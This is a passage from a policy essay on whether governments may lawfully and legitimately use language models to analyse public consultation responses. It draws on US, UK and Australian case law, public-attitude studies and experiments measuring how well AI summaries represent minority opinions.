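The stockyards law required a "full hearing", with witnesses and a formal record. Notice-and-comment rulemaking is much looser, and courts have not required the head of an agency to study the comments in the same way. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* (February 2026), Ascher and Lewis of the legal policy group Governing for Impact cite a decision in which the D.C. Circuit still saw some limit on delegation: an official who relies on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. They admit that the limits of this rule are far from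 clear.

The permission to delegate to "competent subordinates" may extend to language models. In practice it has never been confined to civil servants, and agencies frequently hire contractors to read and summarise comments. At a panel discussion covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, recalled that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. If an outside firm can do this work, it is hard to see why software could never do it. A court could also apply the test for skewed summaries by comparing a model's summary with the comments, without deciding how to classify the model.

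The word "competent" is harder to apply. A manager can question a junior lawyer about an omission and discipline one who invents a source. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) compares models to junior attorneys and research assistants, whose work a senior person must review, and concludes that agencies should not use a model where checking its work would take about as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check a claim that a rule fits one judgment by reading the judgment, but checking that a summary of 10,000 comments omits nothing significant might require reading them all.

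Ascher suggests two partial tests. An agency could run the model on the comments from an old rulemaking and compare the result with its own earlier analysis. Or staff could pick out comments on the new rule that they independently consider significant and check whether the model's summary includes them. Either test would give a court some evidence of the model's competence, though it would not find a warning that both the staff and the model had overlooked. Human teams can also miss warnings, and *Morgan* never required subordinates to be perfect.

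A later *Morgan* decision makes it hard to find out who read what. As the dispute continued after the 1936 ruling, a trial court let the agents' lawyers question the Secretary about how much of the record he had studied and what his subordinates had contributed. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said this questioning should never have happened. Courts do not examine how a judge reached a decision, and the Court thought officials deserved the same respect.

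There are exceptions. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed such inquiries after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. Without evidence of that kind, a person who suspects that nobody read the comments usually has to prove it from the final rule. This is possible if the agency failed to answer an important point, but much harder if it printed a fluent answer to every point without any official thinking about them.

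### Ministers and their briefings in Britain and Australia

Britain has no general equivalent of the APA. A duty to consult may come from a particular statute, a promise or an established practice, and a public body that consults voluntarily must still do so fairly. The basic requirements come from *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), a case about school closures. The body must consult while its proposals are at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

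The Supreme Court endorsed the Gunning criteria in *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2014). After central government cut the funding for council tax support, Haringey consulted on passing the cut on to poorer residents. The Court declared the consultation unlawful because the council had implied in its consultation material that there was no alternative, although it could have raised council tax or used its reserves. The case was about what the council told the public, so the judges did not have to decide how carefully anyone must read the replies.

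The requirement relevant to using AI is conscientious consideration. A council or minister must consider the responses with an open mind but does not have to answer each one in writing, whereas a US agency must give written answers to significant comments. Failing to consider even one response properly can make a decision unlawful. In 2018 the High Court found the decision to close Wimbledon police station unlawful because the London mayor's policing office had not conscientiously considered the response of Paul Kohler, a local resident who had survived a violent attack at home.

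Ministers rarely see the responses, so the contents of their briefings matter. *R (National Association of Health Stores) v Department of Health* (2005) concerned a ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy linked to liver damage. Retailers complained that officials had not told the minister enough about a leading academic expert whose work supported the retailers' case. The government's lawyers argued that the officials' knowledge counted as the minister's. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument because it would allow a minister to decide in complete ignorance. Lord Justice Sedley held that ministers need not know everything relevant, but must know enough to consider everything the law requires them to. The retailers still lost, because the law did not require the minister to consider the missing details.

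The Court drew on an Australian case in which the omitted information was essential. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a mining company had an interest in a uranium deposit in the Northern Territory. A land commissioner recommended granting an area to Aboriginal claimants, but the commissioner's report did not show that the area contained most of the deposit. The company had explained this in letters to earlier ministers. When a new minister approved the grant, the department's briefing did not mention the letters.

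The High Court of Australia held the decision invalid. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister may rely on a departmental summary. But if the summary omits a material fact that the minister must consider, and the fact is not insignificant, the minister has failed to consider it. Nobody had to show that the minister or officials had acted in bad faith.

The principle applies readily to a summary written by a machine. If a minister's briefing reports "62% support" but omits a gate that locks shut in a fire, the minister has not considered the danger, whether an official or a model left it out. The argument that "the system processed every response" resembles the one that failed in the kava-kava case. If an official's knowledge doesn't count as the minister's, the contents of a database probably don't either. But the rule covers only matters that the law requires the minister to consider.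 APIL's point about the two sorts of insurance was useful, but a court might well treat it as a detail that ministers could lawfully leave to officials.

British claimants are also more likely than American ones to see the briefing given to the decision-maker. British public bodies in judicial review owe the court a duty of candour, and they commonly disclose the advice that went to the minister. US agencies usually keep internal deliberations out of the record that courts review. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration* (2017), an Australian federal appeals court set aside two visa cancellations because the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on the papers for both.

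### The dispute over AI in US rulemaking

The argument about AI became urgent in the summer of 2025, when the *Washington Post* obtained a plan to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The plan came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration. Ascher and Lewis report that the plan allowed 0.01 seconds to review each comment, and 12 minutes for a person to review a proposal written by AI. DOGE has since disbanded, but several agencies now use AI to sort comments.

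In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity point out that nothing in the Act prohibits computational tools and that agencies already rely on models to set standards. They think a court is unlikely to ask how an agency used AI if the final rule fits the evidence, answers the significant comments and gives coherent reasons. They expect courts to strike down a rule that fails on any of these, whether or not AI was involved.

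Jones and Ünel also write that, in the process AI would replace, agencies largely settle their rules before they ask for comments, and industry and interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit. But they warn that if a judge already distrusts an agency's stated reasons, the use of AI may persuade the judge to rule against the agency.

In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida, a Harvard law graduate, objects that a rule could look perfect even though the whole procedure behind it had failed. She imagines a housing agency that uses AI to draft a proposal, analyse the comments and write the replies, with a human reviewer at the end. The public might receive longer and more individual replies than before, even though nobody at the agency had read the best comments in full or discussed them with a colleague.

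Aida values the APA's steps because they make officials think. An official who has to defend a rule in writing may find a flaw in it. An employee told to rebut a comment may come to agree with it, whereas a model instructed to "rebut and reject all critical comments" will probably do so. Aida concedes that officials may be too attached to their proposals to listen, but notes that agencies sometimes change rules after comments. Courts even have a test for whether a final rule differs so much from the proposal that the public needs another chance to comment.

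Jones and Ünel and Aida could both be right, because Jones and Ünel are predicting what courts will do, while Aida is explaining what the procedure is for. The wording of the APA partly supports Aida, because it makes "consideration" a separate step before the statement of reasons. If only the reasons mattered, Congress could have left that step out. But the 1941 *Morgan* decision makes it hard for a court to check whether an agency took that step, so Jones and Ünel's prediction is plausible.

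Ascher and Lewis take a middle position. They read the APA as requiring real human involvement, so an agency would break the law if it let a model choose and defend a rule and then approved the result without scrutiny. They also argue that an agency must justify its choice of tool. Courts already require agencies that use mathematical models to explain their assumptions and methods and to recognise the models' limits. An agency that used a language model would likewise have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it thinks the results are reliable.

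Ascher and Lewis describe their analysis as provisional and say it deals with an extreme case. The Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, says that people supervise its processing of comments throughout. Ascher and Lewis do not settle how much human reading is enough in the more common arrangement, where a model only sorts the comments and officials write the replies.

In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry (2026) sets out the advocacy group Public Citizen's position that the government should not use AI in rulemaking at all. Skerry argues that carefully checking an AI-built record, including searching for what is missing, would probably take longer than having experts build it. This objection is serious when the model supplies the evidence for a rule, because it may draw on anything in its training data. It is weaker for comments, because they are a fixed set of texts that an agency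 can test the model against.

### Proposals for disclosure

People who disagree about whether AI use is lawful mostly agree that agencies should reveal it. Aida wants agencies to disclose when they use AI on comments, and perhaps the models and prompts. Jones and Ünel want them to explain at which stages they used it and to invite comments on the choice of model. Without disclosure, a prompt that told a model to reject all criticism would stay hidden, even though it might persuade a court to look behind the agency's stated reasons.

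DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge, in under 120 characters, whether humanities grants involved diversity programmes, which the administration wanted to stop funding. The public learned about this only because of a lawsuit. At the panel that Government Executive covered, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could just as easily tell a model to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender.

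The law may already require some disclosure of AI use. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher relies on decisions that require agencies to reveal the "critical factual material" behind a proposed rule and the methods of any computer model they use. In 2025 Governing for Impact tested this argument in a comment on a proposed rule about federal employees' job protections. The group asked the Office of Personnel Management whether it had used AI and, if so, which product, with what prompts and outputs, and how staff had checked the results.

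Ascher admits that the disclosure rules may not cover every use of AI, since a tool that only groups comments may not supply any "factual material" for the rule. But the request is itself a comment, and if it makes a serious legal argument, the agency probably has to give a reasoned reply, which would at least make its position public.

ACUS's earlier *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is milder. It warned that AI could displace human judgement and discretion, and suggested that agencies might prioritise transparency. It listed issues for agencies to consider but did not require them to publish anything. Congress has separately ordered agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but a commenter cannot learn from an inventory entry what happened in a particular rulemaking.

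A June 2026 article on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls for additional information about how a model was trained, so that courts can start to judge whether improper factors influenced it. According to the article, the federal rules for buying commercial products, which cover most outside AI systems, are unfit for this purpose. Training details would be less useful for comment analysis than the prompts, the outputs and the results of tests on known significant comments, all of which an agency can keep without the supplier's help.

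The lawsuits filed so far are attempts to get information. In October 2025 the National Student Legal Defense Network (Student Defense) sued the Department of Education under the Freedom of Information Act. Student Defense's *Complaint* (2025) states that the group had asked in July for contracts, policies, training materials and emails about AI in rulemaking, and that the department had acknowledged the request but produced nothing. Student Defense (2026) announced another suit in June over two further requests. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, has brought a similar case about AI and deregulation. None of these suits asks a court to strike down a rule because a model processed the comments.

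Former federal officials expect that challenge, according to a Bloomberg Law report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. ACUS has begun a project on how agencies process comments, including their use of contractors and AI. On October 26, 2026, it asked the public for views. ACUS members will consider the recommendations in December 2027 or June 2028, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026).

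## Why being read may matter, and what surveys find

An agency can meet its legal duties and still leave people wondering why they should accept the result. Political theorists call a decision legitimate when the people it binds have good reason to accept it, even if they would have chosen differently. Consultation can contribute to legitimacy in three ways. It may improve the decision by telling officials things they do not know. It may show respect for the people affected by giving them a hearing. It may also make officials answerable, because they have to give reasons to people who can argue back. A table of themes can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

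### Better decisions

If consultation exists only to improve decisions, respondents have no claim to a human reader, because all that matters is whether useful information reaches someone who can act on it. In that case, a machine that finds the engineer's warning about the platform gate has done as well as a person would.

The information in comments can be hard to reduce to a theme. Regulation Room, a Cornell University project, hosted online discussions of proposed US transport rules, including one that would have required electronic recorders in commercial vehicles to log drivers' hours. *Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (Farina, Newhart and Heidt, 2012) reports that some drivers already used such systems and said that dispatchers used the data to press them to drive the maximum number of hours, which disrupted their sleep and made them more tired. Owners of small firms disputed the government's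 estimate of savings on paperwork, because they had no office staff and drivers did the paperwork in their own time.

A count of support and opposition would lose all of this, and a count of themes might lose nearly as much. The story about dispatchers would probably get the label "driver fatigue", but so would comments from supporters of the recorders, since limits on driving hours exist to keep tired drivers off the road. A written summary could preserve the point, but only if it explained that the recorder shows the dispatcher that a driver has legal hours left, the dispatcher tells the driver to use them, and the driver loses sleep.

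Farina and colleagues call this "situated knowledge", which is what people know from living or working in the situation a rule would change. They admit that none of their examples was likely to change the agency's thinking radically. But the point about dispatchers did matter in court. In August 2011 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier, narrower recorder rule because the agency had not dealt with the risk that companies would use the devices to harass drivers.

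People often convey such knowledge through personal stories. *The value of words* (Epstein, Heidt and Farina, 2014) argues that policymakers, who rely mainly on technical data, may underestimate these stories. The paper distinguishes four kinds of useful story, and the Regulation Room discussions contain something like each.

- **Complexity.** Air travellers disagreed about whether a delayed plane should return to the gate, because letting people off might make the delay longer.
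- **Contributory context.** A pilot explained that some airlines' pay systems discourage crews from going back to the gate.
- **Unintended consequences.** Truckers whose legal hours had run out in traffic or bad weather had to pull over in unsafe places.
- **Reframing.** Many drivers objected to the recorder's inflexibility, but equally to being treated as lawbreakers, since the department had previously required the equipment only for flagrant offenders.

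Stories are most useful for finding out what to investigate. They are poor evidence of how often something happens, and usually nobody has checked them. But an official who reads about the dispatchers can ask companies for their records, or forbid the practice at little cost without knowing how common it is.

On this account of consultation, the case for AI is strong. When the Cornell team designed Regulation Room, one member argued that if 100 comments contain one useful idea, 100,000 should contain 100. The others pictured a few supervised students trying to summarise 100,000 comments within weeks, and gave up on simply attracting as many comments as possible. Farina and colleagues made an exception to this conclusion in case software could one day reliably sort and summarise such text. Language models have removed much of that obstacle, so an institution can now invite far more people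 to contribute what they know.

People who write badly may also gain from the use of AI. The law professor Mendelson (2011), in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail*, describes a study of three federal rules in which officials paid more attention to sophisticated comments, whoever sent them. Organised groups wrote such comments far more often than individuals did. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, add that public hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill over shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers. They want language models to translate between participants and help people express views they struggle to put into words. A model could also find the important point in a rambling letter that a tired official would skim. But it might reduce a trucker's story to a standard objection about "regulatory burden" and delete the detail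 that made it useful.

### A hearing

If consultation is a way of showing respect, a person has a claim to be heard even when officials learn nothing from what she says. The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (2021), also by Mendelson, gives the example of a US Defense Department programme to prevent and respond to sexual assault. Its details affect victims' dignity, so victims' views are plainly relevant. Suppose 300 survivors have described how humiliating a reporting procedure was, and one more sends a similar account. Officials already know about the problem, but the state is making a rule about what happens to people like her, and she may reasonably expect someone there to listen.

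A mark in a column labelled "dignity" records that she wrote, but that hardly counts as hearing her. Whether an AI summary is enough depends on what the department owes her. If it owes her point serious consideration, an official could meet that duty by thinking carefully about an accurate summary of all 301 accounts. If it owes her personal attention, somebody has to read what she wrote. Almost every very large consultation would fail that stricter standard, with or without AI, so it is hard to accept as a general rule. It is more plausible for a small consultation about people whom the policy affects severely.

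Mendelson's view falls between the two. She thinks it should matter to officials that someone commenting on disability access uses a prosthetic leg, or that someone commenting on air quality lives among several industrial sites. A table of themes lists the points people made without showing who made them. The Scottish cosmetics pilot also separated the two, because officials withheld each respondent's connection to the sector from the tool. Mendelson also wants agencies to respond to people's views, even briefly, to show that the government has heard them. A response is less reliable evidence of this once a model can write a courteous one to a comment that no official has considered.

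The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali make a broader argument against using language models in formal democratic processes. They argue that some parts of democracy are valuable regardless of the decisions they lead to, and that automating them destroys that value. They also think that people who disagree deeply and have unequal power need fair, transparent procedures to settle their conflicts, and that models which summarise or combine opinions could displace these procedures. Enríquez and colleagues cite Lazar and Manuali's conclusion that models should stay "at arm's length from formal democratic decision-making". The two philosophers do see a role for models in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, organise and hold leaders to account.

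In April 2024 Lazar wrote an essay for the *Guardian* about the British government's interest in using language models to summarise and analyse consultation responses. His research group announced it in MINT Lab's *Can we really trust AI to channel the public’s voice for ministers?*

A rule that separates formal decisions from informal debate is hard to apply to consultation, because the government runs it as a formal step but the respondents do not decide anything. Enríquez and colleagues endorse the rule but still want models to summarise and cluster thousands of contributions, which would replace the trained people who now read them. They say this only assists human judgement because the model draws no conclusions on anyone's behalf. However, when a model selects ten points out of 400 for a minister's briefing, that selection is already a judgement about importance. Enríquez and colleagues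 acknowledge part of the difficulty when they call preserving minority perspectives in such summaries a "non-trivial demand".

Defenders of the tools point out that officials in the past often relied on samples and contractors, so respondents may never have had the hearing that critics want to protect. This is a good reply to anyone who compares AI with an ideal official, but it does not apply where staff did read everything, as in the Scottish pilot. There, dropping the human reading would take away something that respondents had.

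Delay can also do harm. If a sound platform gate would prevent four deaths a year, spending three extra months reading responses would lead to one more death on average. Someone who thinks every respondent deserves a human reader has to weigh that against passengers' safety. But faster analysis will not always produce a faster decision. Some organisations interviewed for the Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023) blamed delays on ministers, especially when the responses went against what the government wanted to do.

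### Answerability

Farina and colleagues contrast rulemaking with elections. Voters don't have to give reasons for their choice, so an election result stands even if many of them were misinformed. An agency's rule gets its legitimacy from open reasoning, in which officials have to set out the facts, consider alternatives, respond to criticism and explain their choice.

Two of Mendelson's examples show why it matters whether an agency answers comments. In 2010 the Consumer Product Safety Commission set standards for infant bath seats. Some commenters wanted a ban, arguing that giving parents more choice did not justify the risk that they would leave babies alone in the bath. The commission did not respond. In 1998 a Federal Aviation Administration rule required owners of light aircraft to replace cracked wing fittings, and a commenter suggested repeated inspections as a cheaper alternative.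 The agency replied that removing the source of the problem would be safer in the long run. Mendelson thinks the agency gave little reasoning, but the commenter at least had a position to dispute.

A count would not have fixed the bath-seat decision, because the commission could have reported exactly how many people wanted a ban and still avoided the question of whether convenience was worth the risk. An AI summary could have been enough if it had put the argument in front of officials and they had answered it. Nobody would have needed to read the original comments, because answerability depends on the reasons officials give and whether they acted on them. For the same reason, a model can do more harm by writing the agency's replies than by sorting the comments. If officials sign a justification that played no part in their decision, critics will be responding to reasons that nobody held.

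Officials often find a count easier to defend than a judgement. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that they turn to figures and fixed rules when outsiders distrust them. British actuaries in the nineteenth century had enough standing to tell a parliamentary committee that no formula could replace expert judgement of whether an insurance company was sound. The US Army Corps of Engineers was in a weaker position in the twentieth century. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its plans for dams and waterways, and it developed increasingly detailed rules for calculating costs and benefits. The figures helped it show that it had not chosen a project as a favour.

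A consultation team is in a similar position when critics suspect it has already made up its mind. It can publish "62% support" at little risk, but it would have to defend letting one engineer's letter outweigh 6,200 others. The published figure restrains officials, who can no longer pretend that everyone agreed with them. But people chose the questions, the themes and the headline total, and the percentage makes those choices harder to see. If a minister gives the percentage as the reason for the decision, it becomes a way to avoid responsibility.

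### Whether sheer numbers should matter

Agencies can also publish a lopsided count and then ignore it. In 2002 the US National Park Service proposed to keep jet skis out of most of Assateague Island National Seashore but allow them in two areas near towns. According to Mendelson, it received 7,600 comments, of which 7,264 asked for a complete ban and about 170 supported the proposal. The Park Service published the figures, discussed safety and crowding, and allowed the jet skis without addressing the demand for a ban. Better counting would not have helped, because the count was available and nobody disputed it.

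Mendelson argues that agencies should take large numbers of comments seriously even when they express only values or preferences. Agencies have expertise in how much pollution a power plant emits, but none that tells them how much risk to health is acceptable in return for cheaper electricity. She does not want them to treat comments as votes. She suggests that they pay special attention when five conditions hold:

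- the comments are particularly numerous;
- a strong majority of them take the same view;
- the law allows the agency to consider the issue;
- the comments are coherent and persuasive;
- they point in a different direction from the agency's own thinking.

The agency should then investigate further, for instance with an opinion poll, focus groups or a randomly chosen citizens' jury, or by referring the issue to more senior officials. Mendelson's best example is a 1997 rule on switches for turning off airbags. About 600 people commented, and nearly all wanted the switches to be available to anyone. The road safety agency thought the commenters had misjudged the danger, so it convened focus groups, whose members said that better information would clear up misconceptions. The agency then sharply restricted access to the switches and ran a public information campaign. It had tried to understand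 why the commenters wanted the switches, even though it did not grant their request.

Sometimes preferences can settle the question. The Department of Agriculture said it barred irradiated food from carrying an "organic" label solely because of consumer preference, as shown by overwhelming public comment. That reason is easy to defend because the label's value depends largely on what buyers expect it to mean.

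Farina and colleagues reply that preferences differ in quality. They describe four types:

- A *spontaneous* preference is an immediate reaction from someone who has not looked into the issue.
- A *group-framed* preference rests on information from an organisation that the person identifies with.
- An *informed* preference follows from reasonably full and accurate facts, and from arguments on both sides.
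- An *adaptive* preference is an informed one that the person has adjusted to what is workable, given the law and other people's interests.

Someone who sends a campaign's letter demanding a total ban on jet skis probably has a group-framed preference. After studying a map and talking to boat owners, the same person might accept jet skis in one small area. Farina and colleagues think group-framed preferences are good enough for elections. But they think officials who write rules should rarely give them weight, because the campaigns behind them use selective facts and present all-or-nothing choices. They cite evidence that accurate information can change people's minds. In one exercise, a majority went from wanting to cut US foreign aid to wanting to increase it after learning how little of the budget it took up.

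Farina and colleagues also doubt that campaigns accurately measure even their own support. The political scientist Stuart Shulman examined email comments on rules about mercury pollution and polar bears, and found that more than half came from people who had each sent from two to more than 300 form comments. Farina and colleagues accept that an agency's political leaders may respond to the pressure a campaign creates, but they object to an agency encouraging people to send comments that its staff will not value.

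In her reply, *Should Mass Comments Count?* (2012), Mendelson repeats that comments cannot serve as a plebiscite, but says that a large volume could still trigger more careful consideration. In her 2021 essay, she adds that a person who borrows a group's wording may still mean it, and that companies also pay professionals to draft their comments.

Neither side would let the majority of comments decide, so they disagree less than they seem to. Mendelson has the stronger case on what remains in dispute. If a campaign's supporters may be unrepresentative or poorly informed, that is a reason to run a poll or a focus group, and the Park Service did neither at Assateague. Repeated submissions are a problem, but only an extreme number would have changed the balance of comments there. Even if half of the 7,264 comments had been repeats, opponents would have outnumbered supporters by about 21 to 1.

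Copies of a letter add little evidence on a question of fact, but they add more on a question of value, because 40 people who sign a letter asking for a quiet beach may each want one. For Mendelson's purpose, a tool that counts distinct senders and their positions would be useful even if its totals were off by a few points. It could not show whether the comments were persuasive, so officials would still have to read some of them.

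### What people think of AI analysis

The most detailed evidence on public attitudes to AI in British consultations comes from a study that the research firm Thinks Insight & Strategy carried out for the Department for Transport between 13 July and 10 August 2023. The firm held three-hour workshops in London, Newport and Glasgow with 71 members of the public. It also interviewed ten people who had recently responded to a consultation or written to a public body, and nine representatives of transport organisations. Participants watched a demonstration of ChatGPT, heard how the department might use AI, and discussed the benefits, the risks and the department's proposed safeguards.

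Most participants ended up comfortable with AI analysing consultation responses. They thought of it as data analysis, which they expected a computer to do well, and they did not expect a personal reply to a consultation response. Participants were much more divided about AI drafting replies to letters, because they doubted it could show empathy. Those in Glasgow were more sceptical than those in the other two cities, particularly about job losses.

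Participants' comfort depended on human oversight. They wanted people to check the quality of the work and take responsibility for mistakes, although some worried that staff would come to trust the tool and stop checking properly. Of three possible labels for AI-drafted letters, they strongly preferred the one that said a human had fully checked the text.

"Human oversight" can mean that someone reads every response, checks the list of themes or writes the final report. Participants heard that a human would stay "in the loop" and that officials would write up the results. Their answers are therefore only weak evidence in favour of the plan announced in 2025 for Consult to handle major consultations without officials reviewing each response.

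The nine organisations had more at stake than the people in the workshops. All nine had responded to consultations, while most workshop participants had little or no experience of them. The organisations were broadly comfortable with AI, but they cared more about careful analysis than speed and expected a person to consider their response properly. One interviewee, who put a lot of effort into gathering information for the government, said "the hope is that somebody will think about it". Others feared that a model would disregard an important point that only one respondent made, or would miss implied meaning that an experienced official could pick up.

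This was qualitative research with about 90 people, so it can show which reasons people give but not how common their views are. Some of the evidence is also dated, because many participants based their doubts about accuracy on frustrating customer-service chatbots, and current models are far better at understanding slang, bad spelling and long, complicated answers. But better models still do not meet the organisations' wish for a person to think about what they wrote.

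In an online experiment published in 2020 by the communication researchers Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, 572 people assessed the legitimacy of European Union decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Participants tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the joint arrangement about as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and the results, but thought that politicians alone gave citizens more chance to take part. The experiment was about making decisions, so it offers only a hint of how people would react to AI that sorts their comments.

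Attitudes are useful evidence about whether people will trust a process, take part in it and accept its results. They also help to show what people regard as respectful treatment, which matters if consultation is meant to give them a hearing, but they cannot show whether the treatment was in fact respectful. The psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley demonstrated this problem in a 1990 experiment with students. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set them a work target, some only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as the fairest, but those who spoke too late still rated it fairer than did those who had no say.

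A government could therefore raise its fairness ratings by inviting comments after it had already decided, or by sending warm replies to letters nobody had considered. Researchers would learn more by surveying people who had responded to a real consultation, after telling them who read their response, what labels the tool gave it and what reached the minister.

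## Experiments on summaries written by language models

Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 responses on the platform gate come from wheelchair users who write that the opening is too narrow for them. The minister receives a summary saying that many respondents welcomed the gate because it would prevent falls, some worried about its cost, and others asked for more staff on platforms. An official who checked these statements against the responses would find them all true, but the minister would not learn that some passengers could no longer reach the train.

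A summary is *faithful* if the sources support everything in it. Its *coverage* of a response is how closely the most similar sentence in the summary matches that response. The minister's summary is completely faithful, but it has almost no coverage of the responses from the 300 wheelchair users.

*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) describes a European Parliament debate in which opponents of a report argued that its support for large companies could worsen inequality. Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, summarised the debate. On one policy provision, its summary kept three supporting arguments but reduced the opposition to a single argument. A summary by Sonnet, a larger Anthropic model, kept many more of the opposing arguments. The researchers chose this provision because the summaries differed most on it,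 so the example shows how bad the imbalance can get but not how often it occurs.

Omissions are harder to detect than false statements, because a missing point leaves nothing in the summary to check against the source. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested detection methods on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary in each pair included a chosen fact and the other left it out. Each method's score was the chance that it would rate a random summary with the omission as more suspicious than a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The best existing method tested scored 0.64.

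Their own method changes a fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. The probability should fall further if the summary includes the fact. This method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 with four small open models. But the models also reacted to changes in wording that kept the meaning, and after an adjustment for this, a simpler version of the method scored only about 0.6. Someone also has to choose the fact in advance, so the method could check for wheelchair access only if an official already knew it was an issue.

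Another language model may not be able to judge reliably whether a summary is complete. In *LLM-ReSum* (2026), language models rated how well summaries covered long government reports. Their ratings had almost no correlation with people's ratings (a rank correlation of at most 0.02), while an older automatic measure reached 0.58.

### How DeliberationBank tests summaries

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked people whether a summary reflected their opinion and collected the results in a dataset called DeliberationBank.

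The team recruited 3,000 people in the United States to give their opinions, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country. The other five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions.

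Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries, with six people judging each one. Each person first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their perspective, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary on the same four points.

People cannot judge every combination of opinion and summary, because a single summary of 300 opinions would need 300 judgments. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a small language model on 3,600 of the human judgments and kept 900 to test it. This "judge" receives the question, one opinion and a summary, and predicts the four ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Each prediction takes about 0.03 seconds, so it could compare a summary with 10,000 responses in five minutes. Most general-purpose models take more than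 eight seconds per judgment, so the same comparison would take them more than 22 hours.

The judge's correlation with people's ratings was about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is no relation. The correlation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, was about 0.20. When the team gave GPT-5 five examples first, its correlation on representation was 0.37, compared with 0.47 for the judge.

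A correlation of 0.48 is low for a measuring instrument, though human inconsistency may explain some of this. Only one person made each judgment, so the study cannot show how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed. The judge did much worse on phones in schools and flexible working, two topics outside the original ten questions, where its correlations were between 0.05 and 0.23. A ministry could not rely on it for a new topic such as platform gates without collecting new human ratings.

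Zhu and colleagues used the judge to score summaries by 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier. They converted the judge's ratings to a scale on which 1 out of 5 became 0.25 and 5 out of 5 became 0.75. Average scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5-mini, or about 3.4 to 4 out of 5, so the summaries were fairly good by this measure.

The small differences could mean that most models summarise short opinions about equally well, or that the judge misses differences people would notice. Zhu and colleagues compared the judge's ranking of five models on representation with the human ranking and found a correlation of 0.60. With only five models, a random ranking would correlate at least that strongly about one time in six.

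Zhu and colleagues gave the models between 10 and 300 opinions at a time. Average scores rose until about 100 opinions and then levelled off. They conclude that the models fail to make use of larger sets. But 100 short opinions may already contain nearly all the common views, just as human analysts building a codebook eventually stop finding new themes. We can't tell from the average which explanation is right, because one rare opinion among 300 contributes only a third of one per cent of it.

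**The order of opinions.** The February 2026 version of the study reports tests of GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model on lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions. Neither model's scores rose or fell consistently with an opinion's position in the list. The introduction still includes "order bias" among the findings, and some papers cite the study as evidence that models favour opinions in certain positions, but these results do not support that claim.

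### What happens to minority opinions

Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions, tariffs and AI in daily life. They asked every participant whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. All the models' summaries represented those who answered "yes" less well than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs (roughly two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale) and about 0.02 on AI (roughly one-sixth of a point).

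The team then used software to find the opinions whose content was least like that of similar responses. It picked the most unusual tenth of the positive, negative and neutral opinions on tariffs, and of the opinions within each of eight topics on AI. The gap between these opinions and the rest averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers repeated this on all ten questions, with 300 opinions per question, the gap averaged 0.036 and ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 across models. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

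Fewer than 10% of the people identified by either of the two methods were identified by both. One person who felt outnumbered wrote that more data was needed to judge the tariffs, which many others had also said. The software picked out someone who thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, and someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha. People like these often did not realise their answers were unusual.

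Some opinions may lose much more than the average gap. A gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 points out of 5. It could arise if every unusual opinion lost a little detail and fell from 4 to 3.7, or if nine out of ten lost nothing and the tenth fell from 4 to 1, the rating for a summary that ignores the opinion. A minister should worry much more about the second possibility, especially if the tenth opinion is the engineer's.

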